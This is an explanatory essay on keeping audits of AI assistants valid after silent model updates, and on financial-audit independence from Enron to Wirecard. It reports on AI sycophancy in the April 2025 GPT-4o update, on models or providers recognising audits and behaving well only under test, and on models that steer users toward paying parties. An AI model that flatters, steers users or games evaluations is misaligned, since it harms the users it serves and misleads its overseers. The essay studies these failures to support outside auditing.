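Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024), in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, argued that rules against misuse were also deterring public-interest research. They asked AI companies to promise not to sue researchers who test in good faith and disclose flaws responsibly, or suspend their accounts. Since anyone could claim to be a researcher, they suggested that trusted outside bodies could help decide who qualifies. More than 100 people signed an open letter in support.

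Some companies had promised not to sue people who reported security flaws, but an assistant's preference for one airline would rarely count as a security flaw. In October 2024 the US Copyright Office declined to recommend exempting AI research from the law against bypassing technical protections. It reasoned that the researchers' difficulties came mainly from companies' terms and account rules, which an exemption would not change. In March 2025 *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, a paper by Longpre and other researchers, proposed that companies accept reports of flaws well beyond security, in a standard format.

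If researchers must register their accounts before a loyalty test to get protection, the provider knows which customers are auditors and can answer them differently. A promise of protection that covers unregistered accounts, with researchers identifying themselves only after the test, would keep the test a surprise. But the provider would then have to tolerate accounts that it can't yet distinguish from fraudulent ones.

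## Whether an audit still holds after the model changes

Suppose an auditor gets permission, tests a travel assistant for a week in March and finds no steering. The finding describes the system that answered during that week. By June, travellers may be using an assistant with the same name and a different system behind it, because a company can change any of the following without announcing a new model:

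- Further training changes the weights. In about a year, OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT under the same name, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).
- Somebody can edit the system prompt. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, count three incidents in 2025 in which Grok ran on X with a modified system prompt.
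- The company can change how much the model reasons before answering. Anthropic lowered this setting from high to medium in its programming assistant, Claude Code, on 4 March 2026, as InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) reports.
- Storing each weight with fewer digits, called quantization, makes a model cheaper to run and slightly changes its answers.
- Routing decides which model or server handles a request. In 2025 a fault sent some Claude requests to the wrong servers, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop*.
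- A deployer can rewrite its ranking software, connect new tools or sign a new commission contract.
- Companies experiment on some of their users. OpenAI tries candidate models on a small number of ChatGPT users before a release.

An auditor with few accounts can easily miss a change that reaches only some users. If a travel site tries a new ranking on 1% of its customers, an auditor with 50 accounts has about a 40% chance of having at least one in the experiment. Faults can also affect only some requests. Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) note in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* that Anthropic's infrastructure bugs of 2025 went undetected for weeks, even though they affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 at their peak.

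Retesting the model alone isn't enough. Anthropic made three changes to Claude Code in March and April 2026 that led to six weeks of complaints, but none touched the model's weights or the interface that developers use. An auditor who had retested the model through that interface would have missed the problems. Anthropic reported that its own use of the product and its evaluations did not reproduce them at first.

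### How often hosted models change

*How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on eight tasks. In one task, the models had to say whether each of 1,000 numbers, half of them prime, was prime. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 84.0% to 51.1%, while GPT-3.5's rose from 49.6% to 76.2%. The June version of GPT-4 called almost every number composite, which scores about 50% when half are prime. It had also stopped showing its working, and its average answer shrank from 638 characters to 4. OpenAI offered the two versions as separate, dated snapshots, so these results are evidence of how much an update can change a model, not of a secret swap.

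To detect a secret change, an outsider needs something to compare the service with. In *Model Equality Testing*, Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) ran Meta's published Llama weights themselves to get reference answers, sent the same prompts to companies that host Llama models, and compared the answers character by character. If the hosted answers differ from the reference answers more than the reference answers differ from one another, the host is probably serving something other than the published model. In simulations with 25 prompts and ten answers to each, the test detected alterations such as quantization 77.4% of the time in the median case.

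In the summer of 2024, researchers compared answers from 31 endpoints (addresses to which developers' programs send requests) at nine companies with answers from Meta's own weights. Eleven endpoints did not match, and some differed as much as a different model would have. Only two of the companies had disclosed any such alteration. Each audit cost less than a dollar, and the researchers published their code so others can repeat the comparison. One of the researchers, Liang, is a co-founder of Together AI, one of the nine companies, whose endpoints passed every test. Their paper discloses his role there.

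Nobody outside the provider has reference weights for a closed model, so an auditor can only compare the service's current behavior with its earlier behavior. Chauvin and colleagues (2025) did this by sending the letter "x" every hour and recording the model's probabilities for the first token of its reply. Almost any change to the weights shifts these probabilities. Over more than four months, the researchers tracked 189 endpoints at ten companies and flagged 37 suspected changes, or 0.86 per endpoint per year. Thirty-four of these affected open-weight models, and none were on OpenAI's 19 endpoints.

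These were suspicions, since the researchers had no independent record of what had changed. When they asked some of the companies, xAI and Fireworks AI did not reply. Lambda and Nebius would not give details, though Nebius said it makes changes regularly.

The 2026 study by Chauvin and colleagues used only the text of answers to look for model changes, because only 23% of the endpoints the team could reach through a large gateway returned probabilities. The researchers set the temperature, which controls randomness, to its minimum, so that a model normally begins its answer to a given prompt with the same word every time. They then searched for prompts on which two opening words were almost tied and the model alternated between them. A tiny change to the weights breaks the tie, and the alternation stops. They checked 53 endpoints daily for 23 days and found eight lasting changes. One matched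 a public notice from Together AI, which had redirected requests for a Mistral model to a different, larger one.

Both methods can detect small changes in a model, but they can't show whether a change came from new chips or new training, let alone whether the model now favors an airline. They also need settings that a travel site's chat window doesn't offer, so they can monitor the provider's model but not the assistant on the site.

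A model can change enough under the same name to reverse an audit's finding. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) reports that GPT-5's balance between helpful and harmful behaviour had reversed between a test that others ran in mid-August 2025 and its own tests through the developer interface in early October. The results for GPT-4o were about the same on both occasions, which makes it less likely that a difference in method explains the reversal.

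### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025, an update to GPT-4o unintentionally made ChatGPT flatter users, validate their doubts, fuel their anger and urge them to act on impulse. The update had reached all users by 25 April. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reports that 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. Late on Sunday 27 April, OpenAI edited the system prompt to reduce the effect. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours. In less than a week, ChatGPT had run on the new weights, the new weights with a different system prompt, and the old weights again, all under the name GPT-4o.

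OpenAI traced the problem to several changes that had each looked beneficial, including a new training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believes the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. Outsiders can't check the company's account without the training records.

No airline or advertiser gained from the update, so an auditor who changed only who benefits from a recommendation would have found no difference in the model's answers. The update still failed users, because the model pursued their approval at the expense of their interests. A company that measures its product by user approval has a reason to let that happen.

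OpenAI's own checks missed the flattery. Its evaluations generally looked good, and the few users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no evaluation for flattery in its release process and launched anyway. An outside auditor with the same tests would probably have passed the update too. OpenAI also didn't announce the update in advance, because it expected a fairly subtle change. The company has since promised to announce even subtle updates and to let behavioural problems block a release.

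### Tying a finding to one version

Several measures can connect an audit to the system that customers use later, or show when the connection has broken.

| Measure | What it establishes | Cost | Maturity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed version | The provider has promised not to change the model behind a name | Running old models alongside new ones | Common for developers |
| Published fingerprint | A file is identical to the audited one | Very low | Long established for distributing software |
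| Hardware attestation | A particular machine loaded the audited files | Suitable chips, engineering work and some loss of speed | On sale, mainly for protecting data |
| Cryptographic proof | The audited weights produced a particular answer | Minutes of computing for a mid-sized model | Research |
| Repeated test set | The steering rate has not risen by more than a stated amount | Hundreds or thousands of prompts for each version | Common in research, often without error margins |
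| Re-audit triggers | Somebody looks again after certain events | Little for the alarm, much more for the audit | Alarms tested; their use in loyalty audits is only an idea |

A fixed version usually has a date in its name, while a name without a date may point to the newest version. OpenAI's clean record in the 2025 tracking study suggests that a provider can keep a model stable, at least for developers. But fixed versions expire. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro changed twice while researchers were designing the test described in *It's the Thought that Counts* (2025), and Google retired earlier versions as it released new ones. The May 2025 version very often tried to persuade users on extreme topics when asked to, and the June version did so much less often, so an audit of one would not have accurately described the other. Freezing a version can also hurt users. A strict ban on unaudited changes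 would have kept the flattering GPT-4o in place until an auditor could approve its replacement.

The auditor makes a fingerprint by running the audited file through a hash function, which turns a file of any size into a short code. Changing a single digit in the file produces a completely different code, and nobody knows a practical way to build a second file with the same code. The auditor publishes the code, and anyone who later obtains the file can recompute it to check whether the file has changed. For a travel assistant, the auditor would need fingerprints of the weights, system prompt, ranking code, tool list and settings.

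A mismatch doesn't prove that the assistant's behaviour has changed, since harmless quantization also produces a new code, and even when the codes match, the company's servers may not be using the file.

Hardware attestation lets an auditor check what software and weights a server is running. The chip's maker builds a secret signing key into the processor. When the machine starts, the processor computes fingerprints of the software it loads and signs them, and that software checks the fingerprint of the weights. The auditor verifies the signature with the maker's public key and compares the fingerprints with the published ones. The auditor still has to trust the chip's maker and assume that nobody has tampered with the machine. The company may also route requests to a server other than the one that signed the report, so the traveller's app would have to demand a report from whichever server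 answers.

A cryptographic proof covers a single answer. The provider first publishes a fingerprint of the weights, then generates a proof with each answer that those weights produce that output from that input. With a zero-knowledge proof, anyone can check this without seeing the weights. Gao and colleagues cite a 2022 system that took 41 minutes to prove one prediction by a small image-recognition network. The 2025 tracking study describes zkLLM, a 2024 system that needs several minutes for a language model with 13 billion parameters. TOPLOC, from 2025, needs much less computation, but like the others it works only if the provider cooperates.

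Few travellers would wait several minutes for a proof, but an auditor could request proofs for a random sample of past answers. If the provider had used different weights for 1% of answers, a sample of 300 would have a 95% chance of including at least one of them. The provider would have to commit to its answers before learning which ones the auditor had picked.

These technical guarantees show that a system has not changed since the audit, but they don't show that it is loyal. If the audit missed a bias, a valid proof means that customers are still getting the biased model. If the ranking software removes the €180 flight before the list reaches the model, a proof that covers only the weights will still be valid, but the traveller will overpay.

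### Repeating the test on a new version

When the files have changed, the auditor can put the same requests to the old and new versions and compare how often each one steers. The number of prompts needed for each version is approximately:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the old and new steering rates, 1.96 corresponds to a 5% significance level, and 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting the change (the test's power). To detect a rise in steering from 2% to 6%, the auditor needs 7.84 × 0.076 / 0.0016, or about 375 prompts on each version. The auditor would expect seven or eight steered answers from the old version and 22 or 23 from the new one. Detecting a rise from 2% to 3% would take about 3,800 prompts on each.

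In *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, Kaplan (2026) also uses the sum of 1.96 and 0.84 for repeat tests, taking 2.8 standard errors as the smallest change a test can reliably detect. Kaplan had another AI model write six paraphrases of most questions but counted each question only once, since reworded requests are not independent trials. For the same reason, the 375 prompts must be 375 different requests.

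Kaplan also sampled each unchanged model twice to measure how much two readings differ by chance. On one set of 180 prompts, the typical difference was about 3 percentage points. Readings of one unmodified model on different servers also varied by up to about 3 points. Those tests measured behaviours far more common than 2%, so chance variation in a steering test should be smaller, but differences between servers could still be mistaken for a change in loyalty. The auditor should therefore run both versions at the same time on similar machines, which is possible only if the provider has kept the audited version.

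An auditor who runs the test every week at the 5% level has a 93% chance of at least one false alarm in a year, even if the assistant never changes. At the 1% level the chance falls to about 41%, but each test takes about 555 prompts on each version. Comparing each version only with the one before it can miss gradual change. Five updates that each raise steering by one percentage point would probably all pass, although together they raise it from 2% to 7%, so the auditor should also compare every new version with the one originally audited.

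The reasoning setting can hide a change in a model's behaviour. Kaplan trained copies of Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model, on medical advice and varied the share that was subtly harmful. The tests measured, among other things, whether the model would decline resources or influence it didn't need. With reasoning switched on, a copy trained on 75% harmful advice did about as well as one trained only on correct advice (1.2 points worse, within the noise). With reasoning switched off, it did 30.4 points worse. If a company lowers its assistant's reasoning effort, as Anthropic did with Claude Code, behaviour the audit missed may appear. Kaplan studied two small models and induced the changes deliberately, so the size of the effect in commercial assistants is unknown. Still, testing at each reasoning setting that customers get is an easy precaution.

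A test set also loses value once other people know its questions. A provider can train its model on published questions, or they can enter the training data by accident as people copy them online. The model may then answer those questions impartially but keep steering users in its other answers. Kaplan describes a 2025 experiment in which further safety training on chat-style prompts made a model look well behaved in chat tests, but it still misbehaved when acting as an agent.

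Keeping the questions private has limited value, because the provider receives every question the auditor sends to its servers. The auditor can write a large pool, use part of it for each audit, and publish the used questions so that others can check the work. Fresh questions may be easier or harder than the old ones, which is a reason to put them to both the old and new versions of the model.

Audits of two versions are harder to compare when the model recognises tests. Kaplan argues that if an AI judge misreads certain answers, the errors largely cancel as long as it makes the same ones for both versions. Test recognition doesn't cancel, because the newer version may be better at it. If measured steering falls from 6% to 2% after an update, the assistant may have become more loyal or better at spotting auditors. Kaplan had two AI judges rate how much each question looked like a test and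 found that the most test-like questions showed no less drift than the others, but could not rule out an effect. A loyalty auditor could make the same check and include requests that real users have donated. Sometimes an evaluator may have to give up. Kaplan mentions one who declined to assess a model's alignment because the model appeared to recognise the evaluation.

### When to audit again

If every change ended an audit's validity, hardly any finding would last a year. But leaving the company to decide which changes matter would be risky, since OpenAI thought the April 2025 update too subtle to announce. A graded set of triggers would avoid both problems:

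1. A cheap monitor checks the model continuously. Hourly checks cost about $0.14 per endpoint per year in the 2025 tracking study, at the prices of OpenAI's GPT-4.1, and would cost about $0.52 on average with the text-only method of 2026.
2. If the monitor raises an alarm, or the company reports a change to the weights, system prompt, ranking, tools or reasoning setting, the auditor repeats the steering test.
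3. If steering has risen, or the company has signed a new commission contract, the auditor conducts a full audit, including the ranking code.

Chauvin and colleagues suggest using their monitor to prompt deeper investigations. They also describe how a provider could defeat it by recognising the monitoring requests and giving consistent answers only to them, though inconsistencies elsewhere might reveal this. A provider can also make monitoring more expensive without intending to hide anything. In September 2025 OpenAI began requiring at least 16 output tokens from its GPT-4.1 models on one gateway, which ruled out single-token requests there.

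User complaints could also trigger a new audit. Users began reporting problems with Claude in early August 2025, according to Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025), and users also drew attention to the Claude Code changes in 2026. Anthropic at first found the 2026 complaints hard to distinguish from normal variation in feedback. Complaints would be less useful for detecting steering, because a traveller who never sees the cheaper flight has no reason to complain. An audit finding therefore needs an expiry date even if nothing has triggered a new audit, and some laws already set an interval between audits.

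## Arthur Andersen and the auditor paid by its client

Every method described so far depends on an auditor who will report unwelcome results even when the audited company is paying. Companies have paid their own financial auditors for decades. The best-known example of the risk is Arthur Andersen, an accounting firm that collapsed in 2002 after its client Enron went bankrupt.

A company's managers write its accounts. US federal securities law requires companies with publicly traded shares to have independent accountants audit them (Congressional Research Service, 2002). The auditor checks samples of the underlying records and gives an opinion on whether the accounts fairly present the company's finances, in all material respects, under the accounting rules. Investors rely on this opinion because they can't see the records themselves, much as a traveller can't see the fares that an AI assistant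 passed over.

A clean opinion gives reasonable assurance that a company's financial statements are free of material error. It doesn't mean that the company is well run or that nobody there is committing fraud. Doxey, Mathews and colleagues (2025) note in *The State of Audit Quality* that the reasonable assurance standard accepts some risk of material error because removing all of it would cost too much.

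### Why an auditor might go easy on a client

DeAngelo (1981), in *Auditor size and audit quality*, defined the quality of an audit as the probability that the auditor both discovers a breach in the client's accounting system and reports it. Rajgopal, Srinivasan and Zheng, in *Measuring Audit Quality*, list this as one of the two most cited definitions. It has two factors:

audit quality = P(auditor discovers the breach) × P(auditor reports it, once discovered)

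An auditor who finds 90% of breaches but reports only half of them discloses 45% of all breaches, the same share as one who finds half and reports 90% of them. Finding breaches depends mostly on skill and effort, and reporting them depends mostly on independence.

DeAngelo's argument concerns the second factor. An auditor's first year with a client is expensive because the auditor has to learn how the business and its records work. After that, the incumbent can do the job more cheaply than a newcomer, and the client would rather not pay to switch. The incumbent can therefore charge more than the work costs. Economists call this surplus a quasi-rent, and the auditor loses it if the client leaves. A client who wants approval for a misleading figure can use the threat of leaving to press for it.

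But the auditor has other clients, who may leave if they learn that it gave in to one of them. DeAngelo treated the income from those clients as a bond that the auditor forfeits if it is caught cheating. Suppose each client is worth $1 million in future quasi-rents, and an auditor that gives in has a 5% chance of being exposed and losing half of its other clients. A firm with ten clients has an expected loss of 0.05 × 0.5 × $9 million, or $225,000, which is less than the $1 million it keeps by giving in. With 100 clients, the expected loss is about $2.5 million, so the firm has a reason to refuse. The break-even point is 41 clients.

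DeAngelo's argument predicts that large audit firms will be more independent than small ones. That is discouraging for audits of AI assistants, since only a few companies train the leading models and an auditor who specialises in them can't have 41 such clients. The argument also assumes that somebody is likely to notice the cheating, and that whoever gives in to a client cares about the whole firm's losses. Andersen was one of the five largest accounting firms in the world, so by this argument it should have been able to resist pressure from its clients.

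### Andersen and Enron

In 2000 Enron, a Houston energy company, paid Andersen about $52 million. About $25 million was for the audit and $27 million for consulting, according to a U.S. Senate subcommittee's July 2002 report on Enron's board. Consulting fees had overtaken audit fees in 1999. The audit fee was also unusually high compared with the averages in the Los Angeles Times' *Enron Audit Fee Raises Some Brows* (2002), which were $9 million for the blue-chip companies in the Dow Jones index and $3 million for nine large energy companies. A high audit fee is weak evidence of favouritism, because complicated accounts take longer to check.

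The consulting fees raise a different problem, because Andersen audited the results of its own paid advice. It had long sold advice alongside audits, and a teaching case from Auburn University says its consulting revenue first exceeded its audit revenue in 1984. That consulting arm later broke away and became Accenture, which has since done work for Anthropic, but Andersen had already built up a second consulting practice. Enron's directors praised the combination of auditing and consulting as an "integrated audit". Andersen earned $5.7 million for advice on two sets of Enron's off-the-books partnerships and about $1.3 million for work on another, the Raptors.

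In 2000 Enron set up four entities, called the Raptors, to hide losses on investments that were falling in value. The Raptors promised to cover the losses, but Enron funded them mainly with claims on its own shares, so they couldn't pay if the investments and the shares both fell, as happened within months. In about a year Enron used the Raptors to keep almost $1 billion of losses out of its reported earnings.

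*Report of Investigation* (Powers, Troubh and Winokur, 2002), which Enron's board commissioned, concluded that Andersen had advised Enron on the Raptors at every step. Herbert Winokur had chaired the board's finance committee, which had reviewed the Raptors, so he had an interest in sharing the blame. The Senate report, whose investigators had no such interest, blamed the directors as well.

Carl Bass, a partner in the internal group that advised Andersen's auditors on difficult questions, began objecting to Enron's accounting in 1999, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Auditor Complained About Enron in 1999*. For example, he questioned a $50 million gain that Enron wanted to report on a venture with the video chain Blockbuster. Enron complained about him. Fox News' *Andersen Whistleblower Was Removed* quotes an Andersen executive's handwritten note that reads "Client sees need to replace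 Carl". In March 2001 Andersen took him off Enron matters.

Fox News' *Andersen Partner Duncan Pushed the Rules* reports that Bass later testified he was upset because a client was telling the firm whom its auditors could consult. David Duncan, who led the Enron audit, said he had appealed on Bass's behalf but Enron's chief accounting officer would not change his mind. Enron only had to object to one person, without firing Andersen or openly threatening its fees. Enron's directors told Senate investigators they hadn't known about Bass's removal or Andersen's worries.

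In DeAngelo's terms, Andersen discovered at least part of the problem and did not report it. Bass's own conduct was disputed. Texas's accountancy board later stripped him and another former Andersen partner of their licences for violating professional standards in their audits. Experts quoted by CBS News were stunned by the decision, and one said Bass deserved a medal. The dispute was still going on nearly a decade after the bankruptcy, according to the Associated Press' *Accountants, Texas Board Still at Odds Over Enron*.

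Andersen's chief executive, Joseph Berardino, answered the charge of dependence with an argument much like DeAngelo's. According to the magazine CFO, he said in January 2002 that Enron accounted for a fraction of 1% of the fees of a $10 billion organisation. The Senate's figure for Enron's fees, $52 million, is about 0.5% of that total. If profits were proportional to fees, Andersen would have gained by giving way to Enron only if it thought the chance of losing all its other business as a result was below about 1 in 190.

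Berardino's figure doesn't account for who made the decisions. Enron was the largest client of Andersen's Houston office, according to Bass. Losing it would have cost the firm half a percent of its revenue, but Duncan would have lost most of his job. A reputation shared by partners serving 10,000 clients restrains one partner only if the firm overrules him, and Andersen removed the person who was trying to do that.

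### The shredding, the conviction and the reversal

Andersen was already in trouble over other clients. The U.S. Supreme Court's *Arthur Andersen LLP v. United States* (2005) summarises two cases. In June 2001 the firm settled with the SEC over its audits of Waste Management, a refuse company. It paid what the Court called a "massive fine" and accepted a censure and a court order against further violations. In July the SEC named Andersen's lead partner on the Sunbeam audit in a complaint about improprieties at Sunbeam, an appliance maker. Both actions came too late to affect the Raptors but before the shredding.

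On 9 October 2001, one of Andersen's lawyers noted that an SEC investigation of Enron was "highly probable". The next day a partner urged 89 employees to follow the firm's policy on discarding documents, saying it would be "great" if they destroyed something under the policy the day before a lawsuit. Enron announced a $1.01 billion charge on 16 October. On 23 October David Duncan, who led Andersen's Enron team, told its members to comply with the policy, and staff destroyed large quantities of paper and computer files. They stopped on 9 November, the day after the SEC served Andersen with a subpoena. Enron filed for bankruptcy on 2 December.

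Prosecutors charged the firm itself in March 2002 with persuading its employees to withhold or alter documents. The jury deliberated for seven days and reported that it couldn't agree. The judge told the jurors to keep deliberating, and after three more days they convicted the firm. Clients had begun leaving once the charge became public, and at the end of August Andersen stopped auditing public companies.

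The Supreme Court unanimously overturned the conviction on 31 May 2005. The trial judge had told jurors that they could convict even if Andersen honestly believed its conduct was lawful. She had also dropped the word "dishonestly" from the usual definition of the offence and let jurors convict without linking the shredding to any particular proceeding. The Court sent the case back without finding Andersen innocent, but by then little of the firm remained.

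Neither court decided whether Andersen's fees had corrupted its audits, since the charge concerned documents. Morrison (2004), a former Andersen accountant married to a retired Andersen partner, criticized the prosecutors for, among other things, admitting that they had never reviewed the audit workpapers. She was obviously loyal to the firm, but this point weakens any claim that the conviction proves client payment corrupted the audits. The notes on Bass and the Senate's account of the fees are better evidence.

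### What Sarbanes-Oxley changed

Congress responded with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which passed in July 2002 by 423 votes to 3 in the House and 99 to 0 in the Senate. The table lists its main rules on auditors.

| Rule | What it requires | Problem at Enron or elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Banned services | An auditor may not keep an audit client's books, design its financial systems, run its internal audit, value its assets or sell it several other services | Andersen audited its own work |
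| Advance approval | The board's audit committee must approve other services, such as tax advice, beforehand | Consulting grew with little scrutiny |
| Audit committee | Independent directors, who may not take consulting fees from the company, hire, pay and oversee the auditor | Managers controlled the relationship |
| Partner rotation | The lead partner and the reviewing partner must leave the client after five years | One partner's career depended on one client |
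| Cooling-off | A firm may not audit a company whose top finance officers worked on its audit for the firm in the past year | Auditors may hope for a job with the client |
| Improper influence | Officers and directors may not coerce or mislead an auditor in order to make the accounts misleading | Managers can put pressure on auditors |
| Outside regulator | The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) registers, inspects and disciplines audit firms | The profession had largely policed itself |
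| Records | Destroying records to obstruct a federal investigation is a crime even before the investigation begins, and auditors must keep their working papers for seven years | The shredding |

Under some of these rules, Andersen couldn't have run Enron's internal audit, and Duncan would eventually have had to hand over the account. It's less clear whether the rules would have protected Bass, because a complaint that an adviser is too cynical doesn't look like coercion, and a company can still make one today.

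The company also still pays its auditor. Congress ordered a study of whether companies should have to change audit firms regularly, but did not require them to. *Accounting's Big Lie*, from the watchdog group POGO, argues that the word "independent" in an audit report is false because the company chooses and pays the auditor, and can fire it. An auditor that loses a big client loses income that might otherwise last indefinitely. This income is the quasi-rent that DeAngelo described, and a ban on consulting does not remove it.

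Moving the choice of auditor from managers to the audit committee helps only if the committee is active. Enron's audit committee reviewed Andersen's independence every year, but none of the members whom Senate staff interviewed had ever telephoned Andersen, and the committee's chairman of more than ten years rarely spoke to the auditors outside meetings. When a senator asked the chairman whether he had ever known an auditor to say it was too close to management, he answered, "They would not last very long if they did that."

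Some evidence suggests that audit committees care about accuracy. Doxey and colleagues had 17 audit committee members each make 12 choices between two hypothetical audit teams. A team's record of correct opinions explained more of their choices than most other features, including the partner's experience and regulatory record. The sample was small and no money was at stake. Committees also can't reward accuracy they can't observe, and Enron's directors believed that Andersen was doing a good job.

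Regulators have since both tightened and loosened the independence rules. *Auditor Independence* (2024), a law review article, notes that the SEC's 2020 revisions mostly loosened its rules. In 2022 the agency's next chair, Gary Gensler, called auditor independence a "perennial problem area".

### Testing the usual lesson

People usually conclude from the Andersen case that a corrupt firm sold its silence for consulting fees. Researchers have tested the two claims behind this conclusion, that Andersen was worse than its rivals and that consulting fees lower the quality of audits.

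Eisenberg and Macey (2004), in *Was Arthur Andersen Different?*, compared how often large audit firms' clients had to restate (correct) their published accounts, using about 1,000 large public companies from 1997 to 2001. After adjusting for client size, region, industry and year, they found no evidence that Andersen's clients differed significantly from those of other large firms.

Eisenberg and Macey's finding is a good reason to doubt that Andersen was a rogue firm, though restatements are an imperfect measure because a company corrects only the errors that somebody catches. The finding doesn't show that the client-pays model is harmless. Clients also paid all the firms they compared with Andersen, so the comparison would have shown no difference if client payment had weakened every large firm's audits equally.

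The research on consulting fees is more divided. DeFond and colleagues reported in 2002 that auditors who earned more from consulting were no less willing to warn that a client might go out of business. Falaschetti, Brown and Orlando cite that paper as typical of research finding little basis for Congress's ban. They argue that the design of such studies can bias them against finding any benefit from disclosure rules or bans. Using a different design, they report stronger evidence than earlier researchers did that dependence on consulting fees matters.

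Another study, by contrast, found that auditors were more careful with clients whose fees made up a large share of the auditors' revenue. Knowledge at Wharton's *Do Accountants Who Act as Consultants Take Greater Care or Cut Corners?* describes this study, in which the accounting professor David Larcker and a co-author examined clients of seven audit firms. They used large accruals, the gap between a company's reported earnings and its cash flow, as a sign of doubtful accounting, and attributed the auditors' care to fear for their reputations. Francis, Mehta and Zhao (2015) cite two earlier studies which found that auditors in individual offices also reported more conservatively on clients that were large for the office.

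These results are evidence against the explanation of Enron given above, that the Houston office gave way because the client was so big, since offices with such big clients usually seem to be stricter. Perhaps Enron was an exception, or perhaps Andersen's people trusted structures they had helped to design, in which case the consulting work mattered more than the amount Enron paid.

However, these fees were not assigned at random. Companies with complicated accounts may pay more for everything, and a careful firm may attract or keep different clients from a careless one. Large accruals can also have legitimate causes. Averages are also a poor guide to rare disasters. If dependence on a client's fees led auditors to give way in one case in 500, a sample of 1,000 companies would contain about two such cases, too few for most statistical tests to detect. The case for an outright ban on consulting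 therefore rests more on the problem of auditors checking their own work than on measured damage.

### Wirecard

Europe adopted stricter rules than the United States but still had an audit failure. From 2016, European Union law banned auditors from selling many services to listed clients and capped fees for other non-audit work at 70% of the average audit fee. It also required companies to change audit firms after ten years, although Germany allowed up to 20 years if they put the contract out to tender.

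Wirecard, a German payments company, collapsed in June 2020 while these rules were in force. Its auditor, EY, refused to sign the 2019 accounts because it could not confirm €1.9 billion that Wirecard claimed to hold in bank accounts in Asia. The money apparently didn't exist. EY had approved Wirecard's accounts for about a decade. The *Financial Times* reported that for several years EY had relied on documents from Wirecard and a trustee instead of asking the Singapore bank that supposedly held the cash. In 2023 Germany's audit regulator fined EY €500,000 and barred it for two years from taking on new audit clients of public interest, such as listed companies.

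Andersen knew of problems and kept quiet, whereas the *Financial Times* described a failure by EY to discover problems. Limits on consulting don't make an auditor check with the bank. It is harder to tell why EY didn't ask. A long and profitable relationship might make an auditor reluctant to question what the client supplies, but ordinary carelessness would also explain the missing letter. A new auditor might have helped in either case, because it would have had to check the balances for itself.

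Wirecard had also hired and paid the firm that first documented the gap. In October 2019, after critical press reports, its supervisory board commissioned a special investigation from KPMG, another of the four remaining large firms. KPMG reported in April 2020 that it couldn't verify much of the business. It had a narrow question and knew that investors would read the answer, so the client's payment did not prevent an unwelcome report.

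### The American regulator in 2026

Sarbanes-Oxley funds the PCAOB differently from the audit firms it inspects. Public companies and brokers pay a compulsory fee that covers most of its budget, and they cannot take their business elsewhere. This removes the quasi-rent problem but makes the regulator depend on the SEC, which approves its budget and appoints its board.

That dependence has become visible. On 22 January 2026 the SEC (2026) approved a budget of $362.1 million, 9.4% less than the year before, and cut the fee by 18.4% to $306.0 million. SEC chairman Paul Atkins called the fee a tax on public companies and brokers. Eight days later he announced a nearly new board. The SEC (2026) named Demetrios Logothetis, who had retired from EY in 2019 after forty years there, as its chairman. The SEC had already removed the previous head, according to Finance News Network's *SEC Appoints New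 Leadership to Audit Watchdog*. Someone who spends four decades at a large firm learns how audits go wrong, but investors may reasonably wonder how strict he will be with his former colleagues.

The SEC may also take over some of the PCAOB's work. In March 2026 it advertised jobs in a new group that will investigate auditors, and National Law Review's *Reading Between the Lines* (2026) suggests that the group could replace the PCAOB as the main enforcer. A practical argument for the move is that the law requires the PCAOB to keep its investigations secret until it settles or decides them. The SEC's chief accountant, Kurt Hohl, complained that firms drag cases out to delay disclosure for years.

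The new board is also reconsidering how it supervises firms. Logothetis ordered a new consultation on a delayed standard for firms' internal quality controls, partly to find out which requirements are unnecessary (Mondaq, *PCAOB Requests Public Comment On Strategic Priorities In First Open Meeting*, 2026). On 1 October the PCAOB updated its plans for new standards and rules after its first public comment period on them (Hagy, *PCAOB updates agenda after comment period*, 2026). Five weeks earlier, Cohn's *PCAOB reorganizes investor advocate and other offices* (2026) reported that the regulator planned to close its Office of the Investor Advocate, which existed to bring investors' views into its work.

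## Experiments and comparisons on who pays the auditor

Nobody can rerun Andersen's audits of Enron with someone else paying, so we can't tell from that case how much the client's payment mattered. Researchers have measured the effect of who pays more directly in other industries, by changing who chose and paid the auditor or by comparing auditors paid by different parties.

### Pollution audits in Gujarat

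The strongest evidence comes from a two-year experiment in Gujarat, an industrial state in western India. Since 1996 the state's most polluting plants have had to submit a yearly environmental audit. Under the ordinary system, each plant hired and paid a private audit firm. The firm visited three times a year, measured pollutants in the air and wastewater, and sent its report to the plant and the state's pollution regulator.

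The rules already contained safeguards that people propose for other kinds of audit. The regulator recertified audit teams every two years and could decertify an audit firm for an inaccurate report. A firm could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row. Yet according to *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013), the regulator, the auditors and the plants all said the reports were unreliable. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees on average for an audit, but a proper audit of the textile plants that dominated the sample cost about 40,000. Many auditors evidently skipped some measurements.

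The researchers and the regulator designed a new system and randomly assigned 233 of 473 plants to it. The other 240 stayed in the old one.

| | Ordinary system | Changed system |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of auditor | The plant chose | The researchers assigned auditors at random |
| Payment | The plant paid a negotiated price, about 24,000 rupees on average | A common pool paid a fixed 45,000 rupees |
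| Repeat measurements | None that affected the auditor | Engineers from independent colleges rechecked 20% of readings without warning |
| Reward for accuracy | None | In the second year, 35,000 to 52,500 rupees, depending on how closely readings matched the rechecks |

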